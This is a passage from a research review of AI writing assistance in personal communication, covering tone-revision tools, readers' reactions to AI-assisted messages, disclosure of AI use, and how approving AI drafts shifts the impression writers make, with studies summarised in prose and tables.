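A tool can also interrupt without suggesting anything to say. Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2022), in *Thread With Caution*, built a browser extension called ConvoWizard for ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum for good-faith debate. When someone presses "reply", ConvoWizard estimates how likely the discussion is to turn uncivil. While the person types, it updates a second estimate every five seconds:

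change in risk = P(next comment is uncivil | discussion + draft) − P(next comment is uncivil | discussion)

A panel turns red if the draft raises the risk, and green if it lowers the risk in a discussion that was already tense. The person can revise the draft, post it anyway or give up on it.

In a survey of 47 people who had used ConvoWizard for a month, 54% said it had kept them from posting something they would have regretted. Then 14 people used it for two months while the software switched its tension warnings on or off at random for each post. In tense discussions, people spent 9% longer on a reply with warnings, an average of 190 seconds compared with 174 without. Drafting time also rose by 7% in calm discussions. This increase was not statistically reliable, but it leaves some doubt about whether warnings of tension explain the whole difference.

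As people worked on a reply in a tense discussion, the estimated risk tended to fall when the warnings were on and rise when they were off. Both trends were tiny (correlations of −0.06 and 0.05), and users were watching the same score that the researchers measured. One user kept rewording a reply "until it stopped showing up orange", which might have made it kinder or might only have lowered the score. The experiment wasn't designed to show whether the discussions went any better.

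Many users found the warnings hard to act on. About 62% said false alarms were a common problem, and nearly half wanted the tool to be more transparent. One complained of having to "entirely rethink a statement" without learning why the new version was better. A small side test in the HAILEY trial had a similar result. Thirty people could get an empathy score for their reply but no suggested wording. They found the score harder to act on than the suggestions, and it had no clear effect on their replies.

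Another difficulty is that ConvoWizard's score forecasts a comment that someone else will write. If the other parent answers any criticism with abuse, a fair complaint about the late pickup could score as badly as an insult. The parent who was kept waiting would then be under pressure to say less because of how the other one behaves.

### Good for writers or good for readers

Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, compared feedback and suggested wording in the same setting. In January 2025, 680 Americans in groups of five discussed cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, and each of the others had one of four optional tools running on GPT-4o:

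- Feedback: the user could ask for advice on a draft up to three times, then revise it or post it as it was.
- Suggestions: the user could pick a reply that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral, or ask for a new set.
- Chat: the user could ask an assistant for facts, ideas or help with a reply.
- Conversation starters: the user could take up an opening, such as a question to ask, or disregard it.

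| Compared with groups without AI | Writers more willing to take part | Rating of other people's comments | Rating of replies to one's own comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | No clear gain | No clear difference | Lower |
| Suggestions | Yes | No clear difference | Slightly higher, weak evidence |
| Chat | Yes | Lower | Lower |
| Conversation starters | No clear gain | Lower | Lower |

The researchers conclude that no tool improved the experience of both writers and readers. Suggestions came closest, and groups that had them also gave more "love" reactions, but dislikes rose with all four tools.

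In the gun-control chats, by contrast, readers benefited most. One likely reason is that Argyle and colleagues' assistant took messages people had already written and revised them to make the partner feel heard. Most of the tools here helped people find something to say, and all four made comments longer.

People may also have marked down some comments because they suspected AI use, regardless of what the comments said. Everyone in a group had the same tool, and people in those groups thought around 40% of the others were using AI, compared with 14% in groups without the tool.

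People who chose feedback got some use out of it, and they seem to have done more with it when they cared about being convincing. In the discussion of cats and dogs, they left their draft unchanged in 42% of cases after asking for feedback. In the discussion of basic income, their most common revision was to the argument itself.

### When a softer message loses its point

Haroon and Dogar (2024) tested TwIPS, a texting app, with eight autistic adults, many of whom already worked hard to keep others from misreading their messages. The participants chatted with Ben, an imaginary acquaintance. If a participant pressed "Send" on a message the app classed as blunt, the app showed how Ben might react and offered a softer version. The participant could copy that version into the text box and edit it, or press "Send" again to send their own words.

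Some suggestions worked well. One participant had ruled out seafood restaurants in a message beginning "Just as long as", and liked that the app's version, "I'm not really a seafood fan!", made this sound less like a rule. But when another participant asked whether inviting more people to a birthday party was really necessary, the app suggested "Should we keep it small or invite everyone?" The participant objected that this no longer expressed a preference, and that accepting every suggestion would leave them with "a very passive tone". Someone else answered "conveying that is exactly the point of my message" when the app warned that their message might seem dismissive of large groups.

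Participants valued being able to ignore such advice. They mostly disagreed that the suggestions or the automatic checks reduced their autonomy (an average of 2.25 out of 7 for each). Several used a phrase from a suggestion and ignored the rest. One said that reading the alternative showed what could be better in the original, and another thought the predicted reactions would help with later messages. The study had eight participants, who wrote to a fictional friend, but their comments suggest that advice can be useful even when people reject it.

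Distortion is more serious when the subject is divisive. In *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online*, Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues (2024) asked 103 people in India and the United States to comment on homophobic and Islamophobic discussions. Some wrote alone. The others had to write at least 20 words and then ask GPT-4 for at least one revision, using instructions such as "Use polite and respectful tone". They could accept the result, edit it, reject it or generate another.

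Participants accepted 62% of the suggestions. Other people found the comments written with AI more constructive than the unaided ones in 64% of comparisons. The revisions were less toxic and much more positive, and by an automatic measure they stayed fairly close in meaning to the drafts (0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1). But this average can hide changes of position, because comments for and against the same law share most of their subject matter. One Indian participant wanted to protect gay people's rights but opposed same-sex marriage, and GPT-4's revision supported same-sex marriage.

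Another participant called Muslims "hardcore", and GPT-4 changed this to "deep-seated religious commitment". The participant was right that the new phrase made a different claim, though many readers would prefer it. A revision like this can also make a prejudice look respectable without changing anyone's mind, and it gives readers less chance to challenge what the writer thinks.

AI can make a conversation sound too heavy as well as too mild. In *ASIDE* (2026), people corrected an AI reconstruction of a conflict they had been through, and one said "the tone came out heavier than what we actually said". Others found words in the reconstruction for feelings they hadn't been able to name. Even wrong guesses could help, because they gave people an interpretation to disagree with.

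A tool could make such changes easier to catch by listing what a rewrite leaves out. Under the calm version of the pickup message, it might display: "This no longer mentions that he has been late before or threatens to cancel Friday." The parent could then decide whether to put the threat back.

### Whether help has to be imposed

In the gun-control chats, the partners of people with the assistant felt better understood, even though those people rejected about a third of its rephrasings. Nothing here suggests that a rewrite helps only if the writer accepts it. It is less clear whether a tool should offer rewrites only when someone asks.

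In the HAILEY trial, people who had access to the AI tool but never consulted it wrote the least empathic replies, averaging 1.13 on the automatic measure. Going without AI can't be the whole explanation, because the group with no access averaged 1.48. Those who never consulted the tool were probably less empathic writers to begin with, or less interested in the task. A tool that offers suggestions only on request may therefore miss the people who could benefit most.

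Interruptions also have drawbacks. One TwIPS user compared the automatic checks to the sword of Damocles, but two others preferred them to a button for checking each message, because a button would tempt them to overthink everything they wrote.

*SpeakSoftly* tested an app with 18 couples. The app interrupts hurtful messages and, when asked, helps couples understand each other's feelings and needs. In simulated conflicts, the most empathetic of its three versions changed both what people wrote and how they thought about the dispute. In real conflicts, a more neutral version had the advantage because it demanded less of people who were already under strain. The study compared kinds of intervention, so it can't show that interrupting works better than waiting, but it suggests that an interruption during a real quarrel should be short.

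An automatic flag should also be rare, and users should be able to override it by pressing "Send" again. Argyle and colleagues' window opened at every other turn regardless of tone. People may tolerate that in one paid experiment, but probably not in a family chat. One ConvoWizard user felt that the tool "seemed to say everything was in danger of tension".

### Who decides what sounds better

Every revision tool reflects someone's idea of a good message. Argyle and colleagues chose politeness, restatement and validation, and judged success partly by whether the other person felt understood. ConvoWizard's model learned from comments that ChangeMyView's moderators had removed, so its standard came from the community that used it. Designers could choose quite different aims. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) reports an experiment on group discussions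 in which one version of the assistant was instructed to put the participant's view "firmly rather than seeking compromise". Two tools with identical buttons could therefore give opposite advice, and users would see the suggested message but not the aim behind it.

Someone who relies on a model such as GPT-4 to make a comment constructive may get one that is more conciliatory than readers would require. Shahid and colleagues asked people and GPT-4 to choose the more constructive of two comments, one that argued from logic and facts and one that weighed opposing views. People chose the balanced comment in 68% of cases, and GPT-4 chose it in 84%. GPT-4's explanations also mentioned politeness and balance more often than people's did.

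Writers may defer to that standard even when they have good reason not to. A Muslim participant replying to an Islamophobic discussion wondered whether their own views were "too biased to meet the appropriate criteria" and accepted GPT-4's neutral wording. Experts can't always settle what is appropriate. *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), which gave 12 trained peer supporters live suggestions as they chatted with a simulated client, reports misalignments between the supporters and experts.

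Most of these tools also put the work of adapting on the sender. Two of the autistic participants in Haroon and Dogar's study wanted help for non-autistic people to adapt to them as well. One suggested an app that would make non-autistic people's messages more direct, and the other said that non-autistic people "need to meet me halfway". The researchers propose giving the tool to both people in a conversation, so that it could also explain to the recipient that a brief reply needn't mean a lack of interest.

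A choice of tones, like the five in OurFamilyWizard's Writing Assistant, gives the writer back part of the decision. But the writer can't tell from a label such as "direct" or "considerate" which complaints the rewrite will keep. A tool that rated tone only by the recipient's reaction would rate the calm version of the pickup message as an improvement, even if the parent who had waited 50 minutes disagreed.

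## Whether readers find assisted messages inauthentic

The calm pickup message does little good if the other parent doesn't believe it. They might find the wording insincere, suspect that an app wrote it, or learn that one did, and any of these can happen without the others. AI wording mostly reads well to people who aren't thinking about AI, and few people think about it unless something reminds them. But once they know that a sender used AI, they tend to think less of that person.

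Some writers found their own text false after GPT-4o rephrased their worries. Writers can compare assisted text with what they meant, which readers can't do because they have only the message.

### Readers who have no reason to think of AI

In November 2024, Zhu and Molnar asked 647 Americans to imagine getting an email from someone called Alex (*Blissful (A)Ignorance*, 2025). Alex was a close friend saying thank you, a colleague commenting on a marketing project, or a stranger applying for work as a nanny or a data analyst. ChatGPT wrote all the emails, which were about 230 words each. The researchers didn't mention AI beforehand, then varied what they told participants about how Alex had produced the text.

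Readers rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, authenticity and diligence. Zhu and Molnar combined the ratings into one score, where 0 is the average for everyone who read the same email and 1 is about one standard deviation above it.

| What readers knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how Alex wrote it | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Either Alex or a chatbot wrote it | 0.13 |
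| A chatbot wrote it and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

People who knew nothing about the source judged Alex as favourably as people who believed Alex had written every word. Everyone read ChatGPT's text, so the wording can't have been the problem. One person who thought Alex had written the message described it as "heartful", while another who knew about the chatbot called Alex "so lazy he used AI".

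The third group's score shows how much suspicion a reminder creates. If readers weigh the two possibilities by how likely they seem, then

score when unsure = (1 − p) × score for a human + p × score for AI

where p is the probability they give to AI. Solving for p gives (0.39 − 0.13) ÷ (0.39 + 0.94), or about 0.2.

Zhu and Molnar call this overly positive, because 46% of the same people had used a chatbot for a message to someone in the previous two weeks. But that is a share of people, while p concerns a single message. On average, participants had used a chatbot for messages on 2.25 of the 14 days (16%), and presumably not for every message they sent on those days. Readers who saw a one-in-five chance that a chatbot wrote an entire email therefore don't seem naive. Only the readers with no information were trusting, since their score implies a probability of about zero.

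The calculation also assumes that readers average the two impressions. Zhu and Molnar point out that readers may instead give Alex the benefit of the doubt, because a false accusation seems worse than being fooled. If so, readers suspected AI more than their ratings suggest.

Seven months later the researchers repeated the experiment with 654 other Americans and more informal writing, including a dating profile and text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner. Dolan (2026), in *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages*, reports that the results were the same. People who often sent AI-written messages themselves were no more likely to suspect that others did.

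### Assisted wording against unaided wording

*Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (Purcell, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-assisted messages with ones people wrote themselves, with money at stake. Alex's emails didn't allow that comparison because ChatGPT wrote all of them. In the 2025 study, half the writers saw optional inline completions from GPT-3.5, rather than finished texts, whenever they paused for about a second and a half.

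The 1,637 participants played a trust game. A reader first sees a message in which a writer tries to win their trust. The reader can then send the writer up to ten points, each worth ten cents. The points triple on the way, and the writer decides how many to give back. If the reader sends ten, the writer receives 30 and might keep them all or return 15, which would leave both with a profit.

The researchers scored the messages with the program Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, which counts how often a text uses certain kinds of words. Assisted messages scored lower on its measure of authenticity, by roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. They also had a warmer and more confident tone, longer words and fewer numbers. The scores came from the program rather than from readers, so the lower authenticity score doesn't mean that anybody found the messages inauthentic.

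Readers trusted assisted and unassisted writers about equally. In the first experiment, the points readers sent and the trust they reported did not differ reliably between the two groups. In the second, which had far more writers, people who wrote alone received slightly more points, but AI use explained only about 1% of the variation. Assisted messages contained fewer numbers, which may explain the difference if it meant fewer definite promises such as "I'll send back 15." Assisted writers also finished sooner, so they gained more trust per minute of writing.

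Telling readers about the AI made no clear difference, but the disclosure gave them little information. In the first experiment, it told readers that the writer could use an AI tool, not that the writer had used it. Readers without a disclosure knew that the writer might have used one, so they had more reason to suspect AI use than the people who knew nothing about Alex's email.

Hohenstein and colleagues had earlier found a benefit from AI wording in live conversations. They gave Google's suggested-reply buttons to randomly chosen members of 219 pairs, and partners couldn't see who had them. Random assignment let the researchers estimate the effect of using the buttons apart from differences in who likes to use them. The more someone used the buttons, the more cooperative their partner found them and the closer the partner felt to them.

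The researchers link this to the suggestions' cheerful language. In a second experiment, with 291 pairs, conversations were more negative when the buttons offered negative replies than when they offered positive ones. But conversations with Google's own buttons weren't reliably more positive than conversations without buttons, so cheerfulness may not be the whole explanation.

### What sets off suspicion

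After the first of those experiments, Hohenstein and colleagues asked people how often they thought their partner had used the buttons. People who suspected more use found their partner less cooperative and more domineering, even though actually using the buttons improved a person's image. Their guesses were poor, with a correlation of only 0.22 between suspected and actual use. Suspicion may not have caused the dislike, since a partner who gives short, bland answers could seem both unfriendly and automated.

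People aren't much better at spotting AI elsewhere. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) cites research in which most people couldn't reliably tell AI text from human text and relied on misleading clues, such as wordiness or grammatical errors. The "replicant effect" is researchers' term for the loss of trust that follows from suspecting AI. A naturally wordy person could lose readers' trust this way without using AI.

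Lee (2026), in *AI로 쓴 사과문, 받는 사람은 왜 진심을 덜 느낄까*, describes two experiments, published by Cao and Li in October 2026, in which signs of AI involvement made messages seem less sincere. Clear signs had a larger effect than ambiguous ones. The participants, mostly Chinese university students, took the role of a teacher. One group of 546 judged an apology from a student, and another group of 561 judged a thank-you letter.

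Participants who first watched a 90-second video about AI in everyday conversation were more suspicious of a later message, even though it showed no sign of AI. This suspicion lowered their ratings of the message's sincerity and, in the experiment with thank-you letters, made them less inclined to return the goodwill.

A short video made people suspicious, whereas frequent use of chatbots did not in Zhu and Molnar's research. The experiments differ in country and method, but they suggest that suspicion depends less on how much people know about AI than on whether they are thinking about it. If so, a news story or a label on somebody else's message could have the same effect as the video, and readers may become more suspicious than they were in 2024 and 2025.

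People's general beliefs about AI use seem to matter less. Zhu and Molnar's participants guessed that 42% of Americans had ever used a chatbot for a message, but only 34% of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues. Setionago (2026), in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication*, reports newer research in which people thought others relied on AI far more than they did themselves. Someone can believe this and still read a friend's thank-you email without suspecting that AI helped write it.

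### Why effort vouches for feeling

The usual explanation for the dislike of AI-written messages comes from signalling theory, which economists developed to explain when people can believe what others convey about themselves. A signal is more credible if it takes effort to send or is hard to fake. Zhu and Molnar give the example of a handwritten apology, which is more convincing than a text message because it takes more time and effort. With a chatbot, people can produce a moving paragraph with very little effort whether or not they mean it, so the paragraph no longer helps the reader judge whether the sender is sincere.

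Zhu and Molnar's second experiment gives this account some support. People who knew AI had written the message believed the sender had put less time and thought into it, and that it reflected the sender's feelings less accurately. According to Dolan, the ratings for mental effort and accuracy statistically fully accounted for the worse impression of the sender. However, a general dislike of AI could have lowered all the ratings together.

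*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) includes messages that make the sender look bad, to distinguish two ways an AI label could affect how readers judge a sender. If readers disapprove of AI, the label should harm every sender. If they treat a labelled message as weaker evidence of character, the label should make the sender of a kind message seem less kind and the sender of a nasty one less nasty.

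In their first experiment, 119 people imagined a text from John, a friend with whom they had organised a neighbourhood event that went badly. John either apologised or blamed them. For half the readers, a label said that John had written parts of the message with AI help. Readers then rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person would be to write this way, and how likely a cold person would be. The researchers calculated

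evidence of warmth = rating for a warm person ÷ (rating for a warm person + rating for a cold person)

A score of 0.5 means readers thought a cold person was as likely as a warm one to send the message, so they learned nothing from it about John's warmth. The apology scored 0.75 without a label and 0.50 with one. The blame scored 0.39 without a label and 0.50 with one, but this change was not statistically reliable on its own.

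The second experiment added thanks and boasts, and asked 280 people to rate John's warmth directly, from 1 to 7.

| John's message | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

Only the drops for thanks and apologies were reliable. With about 35 people reading each version, Khadpe and colleagues could have missed a modest effect on the other two messages, but the label clearly did more harm to the kind messages. When the researchers asked people why John had used AI, half the reasons given were that he needed help finding the words. Only nine of the 145 reflected on his warmth. The label did make him seem less competent, on average across the four messages.

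Effort also explains why human help can count against a writer. *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, 2026) cites earlier work by Formosa and colleagues, who found that the more help writers had, whether from AI or a person, the less credit people gave them as authors.

At the end of 2026, University of Michigan researchers similarly found that people were more likely to question the authenticity of positive AI-written messages than of negative ones (Dunn, 2026, *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity*). Signalling theory would predict this. Readers have reason to doubt a friendly message because it can benefit the sender even if it is insincere, while few people gain anything by pretending to be hostile.

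Greater doubt about friendly messages than hostile ones could be a problem for tone tools, which mostly make messages more pleasant. A parent who receives "You are so selfish" from a co-parent has little reason to doubt that it is sincere. "Please let me know in advance if you are delayed" is more pleasant to read, but the parent can more easily attribute it to the app. Readers may still believe most friendly messages, however, and a polite request to arrive on time can work without conveying much affection.

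### Whether readers forgive light help

In Zhu and Molnar's study, the readers who responded most harshly knew that the chatbot had written Alex's whole email and that Alex hadn't changed a word. To judge suggestions, we need to know how readers react to a sender who wrote most of the message and took a phrase or two from AI.

Cardon and Coman's survey of about 1,100 people suggests that readers largely forgive light AI help with a message. When a supervisor had little AI help with an email, 83% of people saw the supervisor as sincere, compared with only 40 to 52% when the supervisor had a lot. Dolan (2025) describes a similar split in *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere*. People generally found AI-assisted emails polished and professional, but saw managers who relied heavily on AI as less sincere and caring.

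Sahebi and colleagues showed 547 people a work email or a social media post in favour of remote work, and said it came from someone called JT. They told some readers that JT had written it alone, others that an AI tool had written all of it without JT's oversight, and others that JT had partly written it and used AI "to refine and present their thoughts". Readers found both the assisted text and the wholly AI-written text less trustworthy and less authentic than JT's unaided writing, and were less willing to rely on what it said.

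These findings are compatible because Cardon and Coman's percentages compare a little help with a lot, whereas Sahebi and colleagues compare some help with none. A reader who would have found a supervisor very sincere, and now finds them fairly sincere, still counts among the 83% but would lower an average rating. Readers can therefore rate a sender lower for light help and still believe them. For example, a label that mentioned AI help with only "parts" of John's apology lowered his warmth rating by about a point, but he still seemed warmer than when he boasted without AI.

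"Light" help can also mean different things. JT's text was only "partly written" by JT, which a reader could take to mean anything from a few smoother sentences to a complete rewrite. Cardon and Coman's "little" help presumably sounded more modest.

The kind of help also seems to matter. Zhu and Molnar cite research by Glikson and Asscher, who found that people thought an apology less authentic, and were less willing to forgive, if the sender had used AI to write it. The effect was weaker if the AI had only translated the apology or corrected its grammar. That fits the signalling account, since a person who gets help with grammar still has to work out what to say. A parent writing in a second language may therefore be able to use AI with less risk of seeming inauthentic, provided the reader knows it only translated the message or corrected its grammar.

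Describing the AI as a collaborator may not make readers as lenient. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes 16 experiments on creative writing, with 27,000 participants, in which readers enjoyed a text less and found it less authentic if they believed AI was involved. Presenting the work as a collaboration didn't reliably help. But readers of fiction may care more about the author's imagination than people reading everyday text messages do.

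Readers may not mind AI help with casual messages, because they don't expect such messages to take much effort. Diamond (2024), in *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages*, showed 26 people short texts on subjects such as films, gossip and plans to meet, and found that AI labels made no reliable difference to their ratings of tone, clarity or how well the writer had conveyed the intended meaning. The title is too strong for such a small group, most of them science and engineering students. Their ratings are compatible with a label lowering clarity by as much as 0.8 points out of 10, and Diamond didn't ask whether the sender seemed sincere.

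Neither Khadpe and colleagues nor Sahebi and colleagues, when describing partial help, told readers whether the writer had weighed the AI's words or simply accepted them. One parent might see a flagged insult, think about it and write "I had no idea where you were". Another might glance at a full rewrite and press "Apply to Draft". The label "written with the help of AI" would fit both messages, so readers couldn't credit the first parent for the extra thought. They may even misjudge what someone who approves an AI draft believes. Purcell and colleagues came closest to describing a suggestion. Their readers knew that the writer could use AI to co-draft the message, and they hardly penalised it.

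### Imaginary friends and real ones

The other parent knows the sender well, but Alex, John, JT and Taylor are fictional. Taylor is a "good friend" whom 208 adults imagined contacting for an Ohio State University experiment. VICE based the headline *Your friends will hate you if you use AI to write texts* on their negative reactions to AI-written messages. People may judge an imaginary friend more harshly than a real one because condemning Taylor has no consequences for them, or less harshly because Taylor can't really hurt them.

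The trust game and the reply-button chats involved real people, but they were strangers who dealt with each other once. In the trust game, the reader mainly needed to know whether the writer would return the money. Purcell and colleagues caution that trust based on affection may respond differently from this more practical kind of trust.

In a long relationship, people have other evidence of what the sender feels. A mother who has gone to every school concert doesn't need a well-written text to prove that she cares, so it may matter little that AI helped her write one. That may be why the daughter in Wan and Hwang's interviews was moved rather than offended that her mother had consulted an AI. Separated parents, however, may have years of reasons to read each other's messages uncharitably.

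People who know each other can compare a new message with years of earlier ones. If a parent who has always complained in capitals suddenly writes "Can you confirm that five o'clock works for Friday?", the recipient has a clue that a stranger would not. Zhu and Molnar's readers had only one email from Alex, so the finding that people rarely suspect AI may not hold between people who know each other's style.

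### The cost of telling

Participants in Sahebi and colleagues' experiment thought it important to disclose AI use, yet they rated texts lower when they came with a disclosure, which the researchers call the disclosure paradox. Molnar told Dolan that AI users can seem more articulate with no downside "unless they admit that they used AI," and questioned why they would admit it.

One reason is the risk of exposure. Lee describes 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants in total, in which trust fell furthest when people learned of someone's AI use from a third party. For a sender who cares only about the reader's impression, silence pays as long as

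chance of exposure × cost of exposure < cost of disclosing

If being found out reduces trust twice as much as disclosing AI use, for example, staying silent preserves more trust on average unless the chance of being found out is above 50%. That chance is probably far lower for a single email to a stranger. It is higher for someone who uses AI in hundreds of messages to the same person, and being found out might then make the recipient doubt all the earlier ones.

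The calculation leaves out honesty. If a reader is touched by a letter because they think the sender struggled over every line, a sender who doesn't mention the AI's help benefits from a false belief. That is a good reason to mention AI help with an apology or a birthday letter. It hardly applies to a spelling correction or to "Thanks, received", because the reader infers nothing from the effort involved.

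Labeling a message as AI-assisted without further explanation can mislead too. Sahebi and colleagues cite research by Altay and Gilardi in which readers distrusted news headlines with an AI label because they assumed that AI had produced them without human oversight. A sender can prevent this by specifying what the AI did. The parent might add, "I used the app to calm this down, but I meant what I said about Friday." The other parent then knows what came from the app and what came from the sender. Researchers have not yet tested whether such a sentence reduces the penalty.

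Platforms could add labels automatically, but many readers would overlook them. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a German experiment in which an AI label on a short text about nutrition had little effect on ratings. Only about 42% of people who read the labelled text reported that it had mentioned a source. Even those who noticed the label may not have cared, since advice about nutrition doesn't depend on the writer's feelings.

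If everyone disclosed, the penalty might shrink. Diamond describes an earlier experiment by Jakesch and others with the profiles of Airbnb hosts. When every profile carried an AI label, readers trusted the hosts about as much as when every profile carried a human one. They distrusted the AI-labelled profiles only when they saw a mixture. But senders would first have to go through that mixed stage, when the earliest to disclose would lose the most trust. The result also may not apply to messages between friends, because renting a holiday let is a business deal. Between friends, universal labels might remove the stigma but still leave readers unable to tell who had made an effort.

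Another option is a general warning that the sender might be using AI, like OurFamilyWizard's notice during its test phase. It doesn't reveal who used AI, but it leaves every reader unsure, and readers who were unsure about Alex formed a worse impression, by about a fifth of the full penalty for AI. A parent who wrote a calm message without help would also make a worse impression. Attaching the notice only to revised messages would spare that parent, but anyone could avoid it by pasting in a rewrite from ChatGPT.

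## When people approve messages instead of writing them

Senders can lose something through AI help even if no reader suspects it. Suppose the separated parent uses the calm rewrites for a year. Each time, they read the new version, find nothing wrong with it and press "Apply to Draft". By the end, the other parent has received several hundred polite messages that the sender approved but mostly would not have written.

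The worry about this takes three steps:

1. A message is a person's own when it says what they judged worth saying.
2. Someone who approves a fluent draft checks only that nothing in it is objectionable.
3. A person who keeps approving drafts will therefore send messages that they accept but would not have written.

The first step requires only that the sender decide what to say, so a parent who decides to keep Friday and lets an app phrase the message still meets it. But even this is too strict for many ordinary messages. Hardly anyone sends "Thanks, received" because they judge it worth saying; they send it because silence would seem rude. The step is more plausible if it covers only messages in which the sender has something to decide.

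The argument depends mostly on its second step, which is a claim about how people behave. The people in *Reactive Writers* who accepted sentences they couldn't fault did behave this way, but people can do more than look for faults when they review a suggestion.

The conclusion also needs the drafts to differ from what the sender would have written. For any message m,

chance of sending m ∝ chance that the model drafts m × chance that the sender approves m

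where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the parent would approve either a firm message or a soft one, and the model drafts a soft one nine times out of ten. Then nine in ten of the messages they send will be soft, even if the parent would have been firm half the time when writing alone. The model's habits settle whatever the parent's check leaves open. And because those habits push the same way every time, the differences add up over a year instead of cancelling out.

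### What British writers let through

The largest test of this is *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, which compared how people come across in their own words and in AI text they had approved. In the main mid-2025 experiment, 1,501 UK adults each considered three political propositions from a pool of 100, on subjects such as healthcare and immigration. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the writer's full text. The researchers asked the writers to edit this version until it reflected their opinion.

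Writers changed the AI's paragraph in only 23% of cases. The typical edited paragraph was still 96% the same as the AI's version in a character-by-character comparison.

Another 10,017 people then rated the writers' own paragraphs and the AI versions, including any edits, without being told that AI was involved. The researchers left out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, since those writers presumably wouldn't have used the AI's.

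| Readers' impression, from 0 to 100 | Average change with AI |
|---|---|
| The text is informative | +23.4 |
| The writer is optimistic | +9.6 |
| The text is clear | +9.5 |
| The writer is confident | +7.8 |
| The writer's opinion is extreme | +4.5 |
| The writer is friendly | +4.5 |
| The writer is angry | −3.7 |

Readers also thought the writers were more privileged when they used AI. The odds of a writer seeming to belong to a more educated group were 5.3 times as high with AI, and the odds of seeming to be a native English speaker were 4.1 times as high. If half of readers would otherwise think someone is a native speaker, about 80% would think so with AI.

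The three models changed these impressions in much the same direction, which the argument depends on, and made people seem more alike. Apparent confidence rose by about 18 points for writers who sounded unconfident on their own, but by less than three for those who already sounded confident.

Readers' impressions of the writer changed less when the writer had drafted a full paragraph first. Across the 20 impressions that readers rated from 0 to 100, the average change was about ten points when the model had only a rating or a list of reasons, 6.0 when it "improved" the writer's own paragraph, and 4.8 when it "rewrote" it. A parent who types the complaint before asking for a calm version should therefore come across more like themselves than one who asks a chatbot to complain for them.

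"Distortion" here means a difference from the writer's own paragraph, which doesn't always represent the writer accurately. Someone who holds a view firmly but struggles to express it in writing may come across more accurately with AI. Many of the writers preferred the AI's paragraph for this reason, rather than merely not objecting to it, so the second step of the argument is too sweeping.

However, they approved the wording without being able to see the impression it would make. When the researchers asked how acceptable various changes would be, writers were happy for AI to make them clearer (80.8 out of 100) but disliked the idea of seeming more politically extreme (35.0). They then approved text that did both. A writer can confirm that a paragraph states their opinion but can't tell that strangers will find it 4.5 points more extreme.

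The writers could check the AI's paragraph against their own, which made careful approval unusually easy. But they were writing for strangers about topics they hadn't chosen, and people may check more closely when the reply will affect them.

### Three attempts at a safeguard

The researchers first tried warnings with a new group of 669 writers. Most of them had to click past a pop-up before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing a version. Some pop-ups warned that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the text or preferred it to their own.

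The researchers conclude that people probably don't accept these changes out of ignorance. That goes a little too far, because a writer can know that AI tends to exaggerate and still not notice where it has. As with the biased autocomplete, a warning beside the sentence itself might work better.

Next, with 769 other writers, they added a 113-word instruction telling the model to preserve the writer's position. The shift towards extremity was 6.2 points with the instruction and 7.4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. (Both figures are higher than in the main experiment because these models worked only from lists of reasons.)

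The third attempt worked. The system generated several paragraphs, predicted how extreme each would seem to readers, and offered the one whose score was closest to that predicted for the writer's own text. This cut the shift to 3.4 points, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's paragraph fell from 59% to 49%. The selected paragraphs also lost about a quarter of the gains in clarity and confidence. Readers who find a writer extreme also tend to find them clear and confident, so it is hard to reduce one impression without reducing the others. A company that kept whichever version its users preferred would drop this safeguard.

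The changes can benefit the writer. In a trust game, 802 readers entrusted about 1.6p more of a 20p stake to writers of AI-assisted paragraphs. In another experiment, with 7,996 readers, AI paragraphs shifted opinions 1.4 points more on a 100-point scale than human ones. Both effects were larger where AI had changed readers' impressions most. This happened when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so part of the advantage may come from replacing a poor paragraph with a competent one.

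### Doctors who start from a draft

Doctors answering patients have more at stake. Many American hospitals use health record software from Epic, which can use a language model to draft replies to patients' messages. At UC San Diego, the draft appears beside the patient's message, and the doctor chooses "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply" (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*).

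Clinicians offered AI drafts have mostly started from a blank reply instead. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers trials in working clinics where staff used between 12% and 36% of the drafts. In one of these trials, staff used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes New York University research on more than 55,000 messages, in which clinicians' use of drafts rose from 12% in October 2023 to about 20% by the following summer.

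The rate was nominally higher at a Dutch hospital. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) tracked 919 replies by 100 clinicians, who started from the draft 58% of the time. But only 227 of the replies, a quarter, had more than a 10% match with the draft's wording. Among those, the typical reply kept 86% of the draft's words. The clinicians seem to have sorted the drafts into usable and useless ones, which is a more active kind of approval than the argument assumes.

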